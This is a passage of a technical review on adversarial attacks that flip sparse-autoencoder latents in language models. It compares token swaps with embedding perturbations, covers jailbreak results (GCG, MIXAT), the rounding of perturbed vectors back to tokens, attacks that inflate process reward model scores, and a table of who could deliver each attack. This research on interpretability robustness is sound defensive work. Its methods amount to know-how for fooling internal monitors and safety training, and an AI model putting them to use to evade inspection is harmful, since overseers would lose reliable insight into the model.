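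The table does not show how many latents switched on or off. Stevinson and colleagues plotted the overlap between the latents of original and attacked images, but they give no averages and call the analysis preliminary. Their attack targeted the model's answer, not the latents, and they kept only the attacks that changed the answer, so the latents ought to change. Testing the SAE itself would require perturbations that change the latents but not the answer.

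*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures how GPT-2 responds to direct changes in its activations. The model was more sensitive to changes towards other activations that it produces than to changes in random directions. Its real activations were also surrounded by plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. A latent's pre-activation has no such plateau because it is a linear function of the activation. A small perturbation could therefore push a latent over its threshold while barely changing the output, but the experiment did not test this.

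A theorem in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits how far the latents can move, for one variant of the SAE. If the activation moves by a distance $r$, the code moves by at most $Lr$, with

$$L \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is a penalty weight in the SAE's training objective. With $\lambda_2 = 0.125$, $L$ is at most 1, so moving the activation by 0.1 changes the whole code by at most 0.1. The theorem describes the optimal code under that objective, which a trained encoder may only approximate. It also takes the activation as its starting point, and the model's layers may already have amplified a small change in the embeddings by then.

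The bound rules out large jumps in a latent's value, but it does not prevent flips, since a latent just below zero needs only a tiny change to become active. JumpReLU SAEs have no such bound, because a latent's value jumps from zero to its threshold when it becomes active, however small the change in the activation.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares SAEs for an adversarially trained model with SAEs of the same size and sparsity for a standard model. On the residual stream entering block 8, the mean squared reconstruction error was 1.129 for the adversarially trained model and 1.160 for the standard one, a 2.65% reduction that was consistent across three training runs of the SAE. This difference does not show that the latents are more stable under attack. Testing that would require running PGD against the latents of both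 models with the same perturbation limit and comparing how many flip.

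## How much stronger embedding perturbations are

Nobody appears to have run token substitutions and embedding perturbations against the same SAE latents. The closest comparison is Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), which ran both attacks on one language model but targeted its output tokens. An attacker who could freely change one embedding controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as an attacker who could replace one input token. Fort attributes most of this gap to how many inputs each attacker can choose from.

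### Counting bits

Fort compared the attacks on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so choosing one token gives an attacker $\log_2 50{,}304 = 15.6$ bits of control. Each embedding has 512 numbers stored in 16 bits each, so an attacker who can set a whole embedding controls $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits, about 525 times as many.

The same count works for the output. To make the model continue a text with one particular sequence of $t$ tokens, the attacker has to single out one of $50{,}304^t$ sequences, which takes $15.6\,t$ bits. Fort assumes that each output bit costs a fixed number of input bits, $\chi$, which he calls the attack resistance. The longest sequence that an attacker can dictate by changing $a$ embeddings is then

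$$t_{max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in an embedding, $p$ the number of bits per dimension and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one embedding controls.

In a token attack, each position supplies only $\log_2 V$ bits, so the multiplier simplifies to $\kappa_{token} = 1/\chi$. If $\chi$ were the same for both attacks, $\kappa_{token}$ would be about 0.002 times $\kappa$ (15.6/8,192).

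### Both attacks on one model

For the embedding attack, Fort used random tokens as the context and another random sequence as the target. He added a vector to the first $a$ embeddings and optimised it for 300 steps with Adam to make the target more likely. He repeated this for many target lengths and defined $t_{max}$ as the length at which the attack gets half of the target tokens right. Changing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 embeddings gave $t_{max}$ values of 25, 53, 103, 187 and 346 tokens, close to the linear growth that the theory predicts.

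In one example on a larger model, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a single embedding made the model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem.

For the token attack, Fort replaced the first $a$ tokens of a 40-token context one at a time. He tested the whole vocabulary at each position and kept the best token before moving on, instead of using GCG. To succeed half the time, the attack had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four.

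| Pythia-70M | Token attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position ($\kappa$) | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

The measured ratio of the two multipliers is 0.005, and the predicted ratio is 0.002. Fort considers this a good match for such a simple theory, since the two attacks are very different.

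The token multiplier of 0.12 is probably a little too high. It averages three estimates, 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120, with errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004. Fort writes that he weighted them using the squares of their errors, and multiplying each estimate by its squared error does give 0.12, but this favors the least certain estimate. The usual method divides by the squared error instead and gives 0.093. This would raise the token attack's resistance to 10.7 and lower the ratio to 0.004, somewhat closer to the prediction.

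The three estimates also differ by far more than their errors can explain, because forcing a single target token was harder, per token, than forcing a pair. This may be partly due to the search, which makes one pass over the positions and never revises earlier choices.

Other researchers found similar magnitudes for each attack separately. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to place before a Wikipedia passage. On models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they could turn any of the 75 most likely next tokens into the most likely one at least 85% of the time. Those targets are easier than Fort's random tokens, but the result also suggests that dictating one output token usually takes several input tokens.

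*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) placed one optimised vector before the text and measured how many bits of the text the model could recover from it. For Pythia-160M and random words, the vector supplied about 501 bits, compared with the 565 bits implied by Fort's multiplier of 36.2 for the same model. For Pythia-1.4B, the corresponding figures are 1,108 and 2,005 bits. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts.

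### Why tokens are more efficient per bit

The token attack controls far fewer bits, but it needs only 8.3 of them per output bit, while the embedding attack needs 21.7. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model learned to predict tokens from tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors. Every token swap moves the input to a point the model has learned to interpret. Most of the $2^{8{,}192}$ possible embeddings differ from each other only by amounts too small to affect the output, so many of the attacker's bits do nothing.

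Fort suggests that the model may not use all 16 bits of each number. If it responded to only about 6 of them, the two attacks would have the same resistance. The bit count also depends on the storage format. Loading the same model with 32 bits per number would double the count, and therefore $\chi$, without changing how well the attack works. The efficiency gap therefore depends partly on how Fort counts bits, whereas the 200-fold gap per position is a direct measurement.

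Resistance to the embedding attack was fairly stable, at 15 to 25 input bits per output bit, across the five Pythia models that Fort tested, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. Fort measured the token attack only on Pythia-70M, so it is unclear whether the 200-fold gap holds for larger models. The theory predicts that the gap should widen as the embedding dimension grows, because the number of bits in a token depends only on the vocabulary size.

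Fort set no limit on the length of the added vector, so these results apply better to the free vectors of the previous section than to small perturbations. Counting bits underestimates how much a length limit weakens the attacker. In 512 dimensions, halving the limit divides the volume of allowed perturbations by $2^{512}$, which removes only 512 of the 8,192 bits, or 6%. But over short distances a latent's pre-activation changes roughly in proportion to the length of the perturbation, so halving the limit roughly halves the change the attacker can make. The attacker may have thousands of bits left and still be unable to reach the latent's threshold.

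### From output tokens to latents

Fort did not apply the theory to latents, and nobody has tested whether it applies to them. As a rough extrapolation, one replaced token supplies 15.6 input bits, and at 8.3 input bits per output bit, this gives the attacker about 1.9 bits of control. Setting one latent to on or off is a choice between two states, or one bit, so a single token should be enough. (With the corrected resistance of 10.7, it gives 1.5 bits, which is still enough.)

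Choosing a whole set of latents takes far more bits than choosing one. There are about $2^{148}$ ways to pick 10 latents from a dictionary of 131,072, so specifying a set takes about 148 bits, which an attacker could supply by replacing about 79 tokens. One freely chosen embedding would supply about 378 bits, enough for two such sets.

Counting one bit per latent assumes that on and off are equally likely. Most latents are rarely active, so activating one should take more than one bit. A better measure is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the share of texts that already have the state the attacker wants. Kuratov and colleagues' results support this measure, since their vectors were limited by how unpredictable the text was for the model rather than by its length. The table applies this measure to invented latents.

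| Goal | Output bits | Replaced tokens at 1.9 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a latent that is active on half of all texts | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activate a latent that is active on 1 text in 1,000 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Deactivate a latent that is active on 1 text in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Deactivate a latent that is active on 999 texts in 1,000 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Activate exactly 10 chosen latents out of 131,072 | 148 | 79 |

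Some of this fits the one-token attacks by Li and colleagues, in which deactivating a latent was easier than activating one (about 90% success against 60%), except for latents that are probably active on almost every input. Disrupting a text's latents was also easier than matching a target's. This too is expected, because an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces almost any other set of latents, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular set.

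These comparisons are weak support because most theories would predict that specific goals are harder than vague ones. The count also gets some cases wrong. When Li and colleagues changed "sales" to "defenses", the overlap with the sports headline rose by 34 percentage points. If the target had 10 active latents, that would be about three more of them, which should take over 40 bits if the latents were independent. Changing one token was enough, presumably because latents for sport tend to activate together. Counting all combinations therefore overstates how many bits an attacker needs, and the count should include only the sets of latents that the model actually produces.

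The 60% success rate for activation might also be higher than the theory predicts. If the chosen latents are active on 1 text in 1,000, a one-token attack should succeed much less than half the time. Li and colleagues do not report how often these latents are active on ordinary text, but they do report that each one is active on a target text from the same dataset, which makes very rare latents less likely. Measuring these frequencies would be an easy first test of the extrapolation.

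The extrapolation also assumes that Pythia-70M's resistance holds for models over 100 times larger, and that latents in a middle layer are as hard to control as the final output. Latents could be easier to control because fewer layers separate them from the attacker's change. Fort also used random contexts and targets, while researchers usually attack latents on ordinary sentences. Any of these differences could change the 1.9-bit figure severalfold, which would matter for a single latent but not for ten unrelated ones.

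### Whether one attack predicts the other

Even if embedding perturbations are much stronger, they could still be used to identify which latents or SAEs are vulnerable to token swaps, which would save a lot of compute. The available evidence comes from experiments on whether safety-trained models comply with harmful requests.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested 33 openly released models with 300 such requests. They combined six slow text attacks and counted a request as a success if any of 727 attempts worked. They then checked how well three faster tests predicted this success rate: an embedding attack, writing the start of the model's answer for it, and sending the request unchanged. On one GPU, the six text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about 5 seconds, and the other two tests about one second.

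Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding attack predicted the results of the compute-heavy attacks with a better linear fit than unchanged requests did. It also ranked the models better with fewer than 50 requests. With more requests, sending them unchanged ranked the models best, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests.

Unchanged requests involve no attack, so their success suggests that much of the correlation comes from general differences between models, such as how much safety training they had. Many of the 33 models are also variants of the same few base models. The result shows that embedding attacks can rank models using little compute, but not that both attacks succeed on the same requests or exploit the same internal weaknesses. For latents, it would likewise be worth checking whether an embedding attack predicts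 token attacks better than a simple baseline, such as how far the latent's pre-activation starts from its threshold.

*MIXAT* shows what happens after a model becomes robust to one kind of attack. It compares models trained against embedding perturbations alone, reworded requests alone, or embedding perturbations added to reworded requests. The table shows how often GCG still succeeded against each model.

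| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 47.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Embedding perturbations | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Reworded requests | 55% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Perturbed reworded requests | 12.5% | 22.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

Training against embedding perturbations greatly reduced GCG's success on all four models, while training on reworded text barely helped on three of them. (The 12.5% rate for Zephyr is for a model retrained for the paper, and the 5% mentioned earlier is for the released version.) It makes sense that the two attacks exploit a shared weakness, since GCG also relies on embedding gradients. This is relevant to latents because the token attacks on them also use GCG.

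The next table uses a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. Some of these attacks reword the request.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Reworded requests | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
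| Perturbed reworded requests | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |

Training on one kind of attack left every model open to most requests, while combining the two brought the attack success rate down to 25% or less. Training on both kinds separately, without adding perturbations to the reworded text, gave rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama, which is worse than the combination but much better than either kind alone.

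These rates come from 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Differences of 5 or 10 points could be noise, but the large differences are clear. By analogy, an SAE latent that responds correctly under every small perturbation of a sentence might still misfire when a token swap or rewording moves the sentence much farther.

### Why published rates do not line up

The 60% and 90% success rates of token attacks on latents may not be comparable with the success rate of a future embedding attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates have little meaning, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Its example is attacks on safety training, but the problem is at least as serious for latents.

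One difference is how the papers count success. Li and colleagues average over every position in the text, while Beyer and colleagues count a success if any of 727 attempts works. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Likewise, a latent that flips at only 1 of 16 positions scores about 6% when averaged over positions but counts as a full success for an attacker who can choose the position.

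In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked text classifiers of many sizes and found that the success rate rises smoothly as the attacker uses more compute. A single success rate therefore applies only to one amount of compute, and a weak attack given a lot of compute can look better than a strong attack given little.

The papers also measure success differently. Saiyed and colleagues count harmful outputs, Fort counts correct output tokens, and Li and colleagues count latents that switch on or off. The choice of latents matters as much, since it alone accounts for the difference between the 0% and 60% activation rates that Li and colleagues report. An embedding attack with a 95% success rate on easily flipped latents could well be weaker than a token attack with a 60% success rate on difficult ones.

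### A matched test

A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same latents and inputs, varying only whether the attacker edits tokens or embeddings. Gemma 2 2B and its public SAEs would be suitable because Li and colleagues have already run token attacks on their latents.

The latents should all be live, and the tester should record how often each is active on ordinary text. The tester should also record how far each latent's pre-activation starts from its threshold, divided by the length of its encoder row, since this distance may predict much of the success of either attack.

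Both attacks should use the same surrogate loss and on/off test, change one token position at a time, and read the latent at the same later position, for instance the word where it normally activates. Attacking one position at a time removes most of the embedding attack's saving in compute. With the settings from the previous section, the embedding attack takes 11,250 forward-pass equivalents (750 for each of 15 positions), while the token search tests about 15,000 candidates.

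The limit on the added vector is the hardest part to match, because a token edit has no natural equivalent length. One solution is to find a swap that flips a latent, replacing token $a$ with token $b$, and give the embedding attack a limit of $\|e_b - e_a\|$. This limit allows the perturbation $e_b - e_a$, so the embedding attack can always do at least as well as the swap. If it fails, the optimiser has missed a perturbation that works, and starting one run from $e_b - e_a$ would fix this.

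The tester can then reduce the limit until embedding perturbations flip the same share of latents as token swaps do. If this happens at 8% of the average swap distance, one could say that, for these latents, a perturbation 8% as long as the average token swap is as effective as the best swap the search found. This would be a more useful measure of strength than a ratio of success rates, because it does not depend on an arbitrary limit.

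At this reduced limit, the tester can also check whether the two attacks flip the same latents. Suppose each flips 60% of them. If the attacks were unrelated, 36% of the latents would flip under both, and if they exploited the same weaknesses, 60% would. Comparing the observed overlap with these two figures, among latents that start at similar distances from their thresholds, would show whether an embedding attack, which takes less compute, can predict the results of a token search.

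Each attack also needs a random control. For tokens, this could be adapted from the simplest attack in Howe and colleagues, which adds ten random tokens to a text and redraws them until it succeeds or reaches a set number of model calls. The version for latents would try as many random single-token replacements as the token search tests candidates. Reporting both the average and the best result from these replacements would separate the effect of the search from the effect of having many attempts.

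For embeddings, the control is a random perturbation of the same length. If the pre-activation is roughly linear in the perturbation, a random vector changes it by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as the best vector does. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so this is about 2%. The best of 1,000 random directions would reach about 7% of the optimised effect. If random directions had much larger effects than this, many directions would flip the latents, and optimisation would explain little of the attack's success.

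The random tokens are likely to do much better than the random directions, because a random token can move the embedding far and introduce a new meaning. The tester should therefore run the same probes and output comparisons on the changed inputs from both attacks and both controls.

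## Turning a perturbed embedding back into text

An embedding attack on a latent produces vectors that almost never match any token's embedding. To turn them into text with the same effect, the attacker has to replace each vector with a real token. The attack usually loses some or all of its effect in this step, and this loss is called the discretisation gap.

### Rounding to the nearest token

The simplest method, nearest-token projection, replaces each optimised vector $v_i$ with the token whose embedding is closest to it:

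$$t_i^* = \arg\min_{t} \|v_i - e_t\|_2$$

If the perturbation is small, the closest token is usually the original one, so rounding gives back the original text and the original latents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, checked this on Llama 3.2 3B, using texts from six tasks. They perturbed the embeddings with one step of PGD under an L2 limit of 0.1, then replaced each perturbed vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. Every token came back unchanged in all six tasks. Even in the closest case, the original token beat the next best by 0.073 in cosine similarity. (The perturbations had an average length of 0.04 to 0.06, so they were milder than the limit suggests.)

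Perturbations too small to change a token can still affect the model. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, a PGD attack on the embeddings cut a model's average score on the six tasks from 53 to 32 points. They did not count recovered tokens for these perturbations, but if the perturbed embeddings also round to the original text, rounding would undo the entire drop.

A large perturbation fails because the nearest token, even if it is a new one, is too far from the optimised vector to have the same effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* studied this with a single vector, placed before a maths question, that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the vector worked on all of the first 50 test questions. Rounding it to the nearest token typically returned the attack loss to its level before optimisation. The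 paper concludes that the projection error, the distance between the vector and the nearest token's embedding, is often larger than the attack can tolerate.

The researchers optimised two vectors from different random seeds and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector tolerates small shifts. When they rounded each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

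They then tried to make the vector more tolerant by adding random noise to it at every training step. The numbers in the model's embedding table have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the optimisation converged even with noise of standard deviation 0.2. A noise vector of that size is roughly ten times as long as a typical token embedding, yet rounding still destroyed the effect.

This result is puzzling if a single distance determines how much change the attack tolerates, but there are two plausible explanations. One is that random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the few directions that matter to the attack, whereas rounding removes the displacement that the optimiser added. The other is that the vector may have moved very far from all the tokens, because nothing limited its length. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the optimiser could have moved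 each coordinate by up to about 1, or 50 times the spread of the embedding table. Measuring the length of the final vector would help to decide between these explanations.

The researchers also tried rounding during optimisation. Every 300 steps, they replaced the vector with the nearest token embedding and continued. The loss jumped at each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink. Other distance measures, a lower-dimensional projection and a longer prefix of ten vectors did not solve the problem.

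Distance is a poor criterion for choosing a token because it ignores direction. Suppose the gradient of a latent's pre-activation has length 5 at the optimised vector. Token P is 0.4 away, directly against the gradient, and token Q is 0.6 away, perpendicular to it. To first order, rounding to P lowers the pre-activation by 2.0 and rounding to Q does not change it, but nearest-token projection chooses P. GCG avoids this problem because it ranks tokens by their estimated effect on the loss.

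### Relaxing the choice of token

A relaxation keeps the optimisation continuous but ties it to the vocabulary from the start. At each position $i$, the attacker optimises a probability $p_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ and gives the model the weighted average of the token embeddings:

$$\tilde{e}_i = \sum_{v} p_{i,v}\, e_v$$

The embedding $\tilde{e}_i$ is an average of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. It is differentiable with respect to those probabilities, so the attacker can change them all at once. When one probability reaches 1, $\tilde{e}_i$ is exactly that token's embedding and the discretisation gap disappears.

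To push the probabilities towards that point, the attacker subtracts an entropy penalty from the quantity $J$ that the attack maximises:

$$J - \lambda \sum_i H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_v p_{i,v} \log p_{i,v}$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one token has all the probability. It is 0.69 for an even mix of two tokens and 11.5 for an even mix of 100,000. The attacker starts with a small $\lambda$ so that the search can explore mixtures, then raises it gradually.

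The penalty has to be large enough relative to $J$. Suppose that an even mix of two tokens gives a latent a pre-activation of 2.0, while the tokens alone give 0.3 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the mix scores 1.93 after the penalty, still far above either token. The better token scores higher than the mix only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.2. If the attacker stops before $\lambda$ reaches that value and picks the most probable token, most of the activation disappears, just as it does after nearest-token projection.

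### A test on reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, optimised both free vectors and relaxed tokens against process reward models, which score the individual steps of a written solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and searched for additions that would raise all eight scores. They then tested the same additions on eight solutions from the 2025 competition.

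A single continuous vector substantially raised the average score on the smallest model, Skywork 1.5B, though they show this in a plot and give no number in the text. For real tokens, they used the relaxation with an entropy weight that rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. They also added random noise to the token scores before converting them to probabilities, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The two Skywork models and the Qwen model learned different scoring tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

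| Model and solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, optimised on | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 1.5B, held out | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B, optimised on | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork 7B, held out | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B, optimised on | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 7B, held out | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

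On Skywork 1.5B, one real token raised the score by only 0.05, while one free vector raised it substantially. This is the clearest sign of a gap between real tokens and free vectors, although part of it may come from the vector's unlimited length. With 100 tokens, the relaxation reached 0.954, and the effect carried over to the held-out solutions. The tokens it found were mostly connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting tokens. At least on this model, a text attacker can make up for the gap by adding many more tokens.

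The low scores on the two larger models may reflect a failed search, though Tiwari and colleagues read them as partial robustness for Skywork 7B and full resistance for Qwen. On Qwen, the best result with added tokens was well below the score with no added tokens, even on the solutions used in the search. A harmless token such as a line break would presumably have done better, unless any insertion lowers the score. Trying a second search method, such as GCG, on the same models would help distinguish robustness from a failed search.

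For an SAE latent, the attacker would replace the reward with the latent's surrogate loss. A relaxation offers little advantage when only one token may change, because the attacker can test the whole vocabulary at that position. It is more promising when several tokens have to change together, as in the "New York" example, because it adjusts every position at once instead of swapping one token at a time.

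### Whether any text reaches the same state

Rounding and relaxation can fail because the search misses suitable text or because none exists. An internal state is prompt-reachable if some text prompt produces it in the unmodified model, and recent theorems show that most states are not.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that if a model's initial parameters are random, the probability that any two prompts give the same residual stream vector at their last tokens is zero. This remains true after a finite number of training steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a separate proof, but only for models at initialisation. One can therefore, in principle, recover a prompt exactly from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does this one position at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the activation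 at that position.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, used this result to study activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's residual stream. They proved that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activation.

The intuition is that there are infinitely many points in activation space but only a countable number of prompts, each of which accounts for one point. A shifted activation would have to land exactly on one of these points. To prove that it doesn't, Mishra and colleagues take the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation of some other prompt, and treat it as a function of the model's parameters:

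$$g(\Theta) = \|r'_k(\Theta) - (r_i(\Theta) + v)\|^2$$

Here $r'_k$ is the other prompt's activation at position $k$, and $r_i$ is the activation at position $i$ of the steered run, just before the vector is added. The function $g$ is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore only need one choice of parameters for which $g$ is above zero, and they construct one by hand. Since there are countably many pairs of prompts and positions, the probability of a match with any of them is also zero.

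They prove this for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, which is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. A third theorem shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next position.

### The assumptions

The theorems require the model's activation functions to be smooth, like GELU, so they don't cover models that use ReLU. The SAE's activation function doesn't matter to the theorems, because they concern the residual stream. The theorems also assume random initial parameters and a finite number of training steps, and real models meet both conditions.

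For the usual steering vectors, Mishra and colleagues also assume that the prompts in each set differ in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt. Read literally, the second condition fails for many chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same marker token. This probably does not affect the conclusion, because subtracting the averages cancels out a token that every prompt in both sets shares.

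The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round them, so two prompts could in principle produce the same activation vector. An activation vector in the smaller Gemma 2 model has 2,304 numbers. At 16 bits each, that allows $2^{36{,}864}$ possible vectors, compared with about $2^{180}$ ten-token prompts. An accidental match would be extremely unlikely unless the activations were concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible vectors. Mishra and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with 4 bits per parameter and found the same pattern as in the full-precision model.

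### The experiments and their distances

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. They first ran SipIt on ordinary activations and recovered the prompts. The best token's activation was at a distance of about zero from the original, and the next best token was far behind. On steered activations, SipIt failed at the very first token for every model and prompt, because even the closest token left a distance well above zero. (They plot the distances for each model separately, and the values are not comparable across models because Gemma's activations are much larger.)

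Choosing the closest token usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. This matches what Liu and colleagues found for small embedding perturbations. In both cases, the changed state is not one that any text produces, but it is still closest to the state of the original text.

They then tested whether longer prompts could bring the model's activations closer to the steered ones, placing between 1 and 64 examples of steered responses before the test prompt. On Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model's answers began to resemble the steered ones at 32 or 64 examples. On the other models, the distance was roughly flat or rose slightly. In another test, Llama copied a steered response word for word on request, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

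These experiments cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, so the conclusion rests mainly on the theorem. The nearest states found in the experiments were not very near, which the theorem alone does not imply. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get.

### What this means for a latent

The theorem rules out exact matches, in which thousands of numbers must be equal, but an attacker doesn't need one to flip a latent. Under JumpReLU, a latent is active when $w_t^\top h + b_t > \theta_t$, so two hidden states give it the same status if they lie on the same side of a plane. They can be far apart in directions perpendicular to $w_t$ without affecting the latent, so the distances that Mishra and colleagues measured do not show whether text can reproduce its status.

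To reproduce the on/off status of every latent, a text has to satisfy one inequality for each of them. It certainly does so if its activation is closer to the perturbed one than

$$r = \min_i \frac{|\tilde{z}^{(i)} - \theta_i|}{\|w_i\|}$$

where $\tilde{z}^{(i)}$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ in the perturbed state. Suppose all encoder rows have length 1, one latent is 0.6 above its threshold and another is 0.02 below. The first latent stays on for any shift shorter than 0.6, but the guarantee for both only holds up to 0.02. An SAE with 16,000 or more latents probably has some very close to their thresholds, so $r$ is likely to be tiny. Texts further away can still match, and a mismatch in a latent that barely crosses its threshold hardly matters for interpretation.

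There are also enough short prompts for each set of 10 latents to have its own, since Gemma 2 has about $2^{162}$ possible nine-token prompts and only $2^{148}$ possible sets. But a set that combines ten unrelated concepts may have no matching short prompt, or no matching prompt of any length.

The evidence suggests that text is often enough to activate a single live latent. Li and colleagues activated over 60% of their chosen latents with one token, and text from evolutionary prompt optimisation drove many latents above their recorded maximum on ordinary text. If a dead latent's pre-activation is negative on every prompt, however, no text can activate it, but an embedding perturbation might, by moving the residual stream to a state that no text produces.

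### From steering vectors to perturbed embeddings

The theorems concern a vector added to the residual stream, whereas an embedding perturbation changes the model's input, but the central argument still applies to a random perturbation $\delta$. Let $H(E + \delta)$ be the activation computed from the perturbed embeddings, and $h'$ the activation that some prompt produces. Under the same assumptions, the squared distance between them is an analytic function of $\delta$, and it isn't zero for every $\delta$ because the activation changes with the input. For a random $\delta$, $H(E + \delta)$ therefore equals $h'$ with probability zero, and the probability that it equals the activation of any prompt at all is also zero.

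An attacker's $\delta$ is not random, though. If the limit allows it, the attacker can set $\delta$ to $e_b - e_a$, which is a token substitution and so gives a state that a prompt can reach. Nothing in PGD makes it stop at exactly that point, so the states it finds are probably unreachable too, but a proof would have to account for the optimisation, as Mishra and colleagues did for their steering vectors.

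*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that transformers with a common form of layer normalisation are almost always surjective when the attacker controls the input embeddings directly, meaning that any given output vectors can be produced by some input. The result also covers stacks of layers, which suggests that free embeddings could reach any residual stream state that an SAE reads, including states that no text produces. The proof does not establish how long the vectors must be or whether an optimiser can find them. Mishra and colleagues likewise state that their claim does not extend to free vectors, but when they optimised up to 15 of them per prompt, the model still failed to reproduce the steered responses. In one example, the tokens nearest to the best four vectors formed a fragment of Czech, and the model answered as it normally would.

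The size of the gap for latents therefore has to be measured. The matched test of the two attacks could help if the tester also recorded the smallest number of token edits that flips each latent. If a few edits that preserve the meaning are usually enough, embedding attacks reveal weaknesses that text also triggers. If the search succeeds only by writing the concept into the text, the latent is responding correctly to the edited text, and the embedding attack has found a failure that may not occur on any prompt.

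## Who can change tokens and who can change embeddings

An attacker has to measure a latent, and usually needs gradients as well, to find a change that flips it. They then need control over part of the model's input to deliver the change. Once someone has found a token substitution, anyone who can type into the model can use it. An embedding perturbation can't be typed as text, so only someone who controls what enters the first layer can deliver it.

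| Who | What they can change | Gradients and SAE weights | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a text interface | Tokens in their own messages | Only if the model and its SAE are public | Anyone who reads the conversation |
| Author of a document that the model reads | Tokens in the document | Only if the model and its SAE are public | Anyone who reads the document |
| User who uploads an image | Pixels, and through them the image embeddings | Only if the model and its SAE are public | Few people by eye, if the change is small |
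| Operator of a system that feeds retrieved vectors to the model | The vectors themselves | Depends on the model | Someone who inspects the vectors or activations |
| Holder of open weights | Anything, on their own copy | Gradients always, and an SAE if one is public or they train one | Nobody else, unless others use the copy |
| Developer or auditor | Anything, if the auditor has full access | Yes for the developer, by agreement for the auditor | They have no reason to hide the change |

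### Text users and document authors

A user of a closed model cannot see its latents. The model's answers are a poor substitute because they do not depend on the SAE and may stay the same when a latent flips. Searching without gradients does not solve this. Saiyed and colleagues describe BEAST, which builds text by beam search and scores each candidate on the model itself, but an attacker would still need the SAE to score candidates by a latent.

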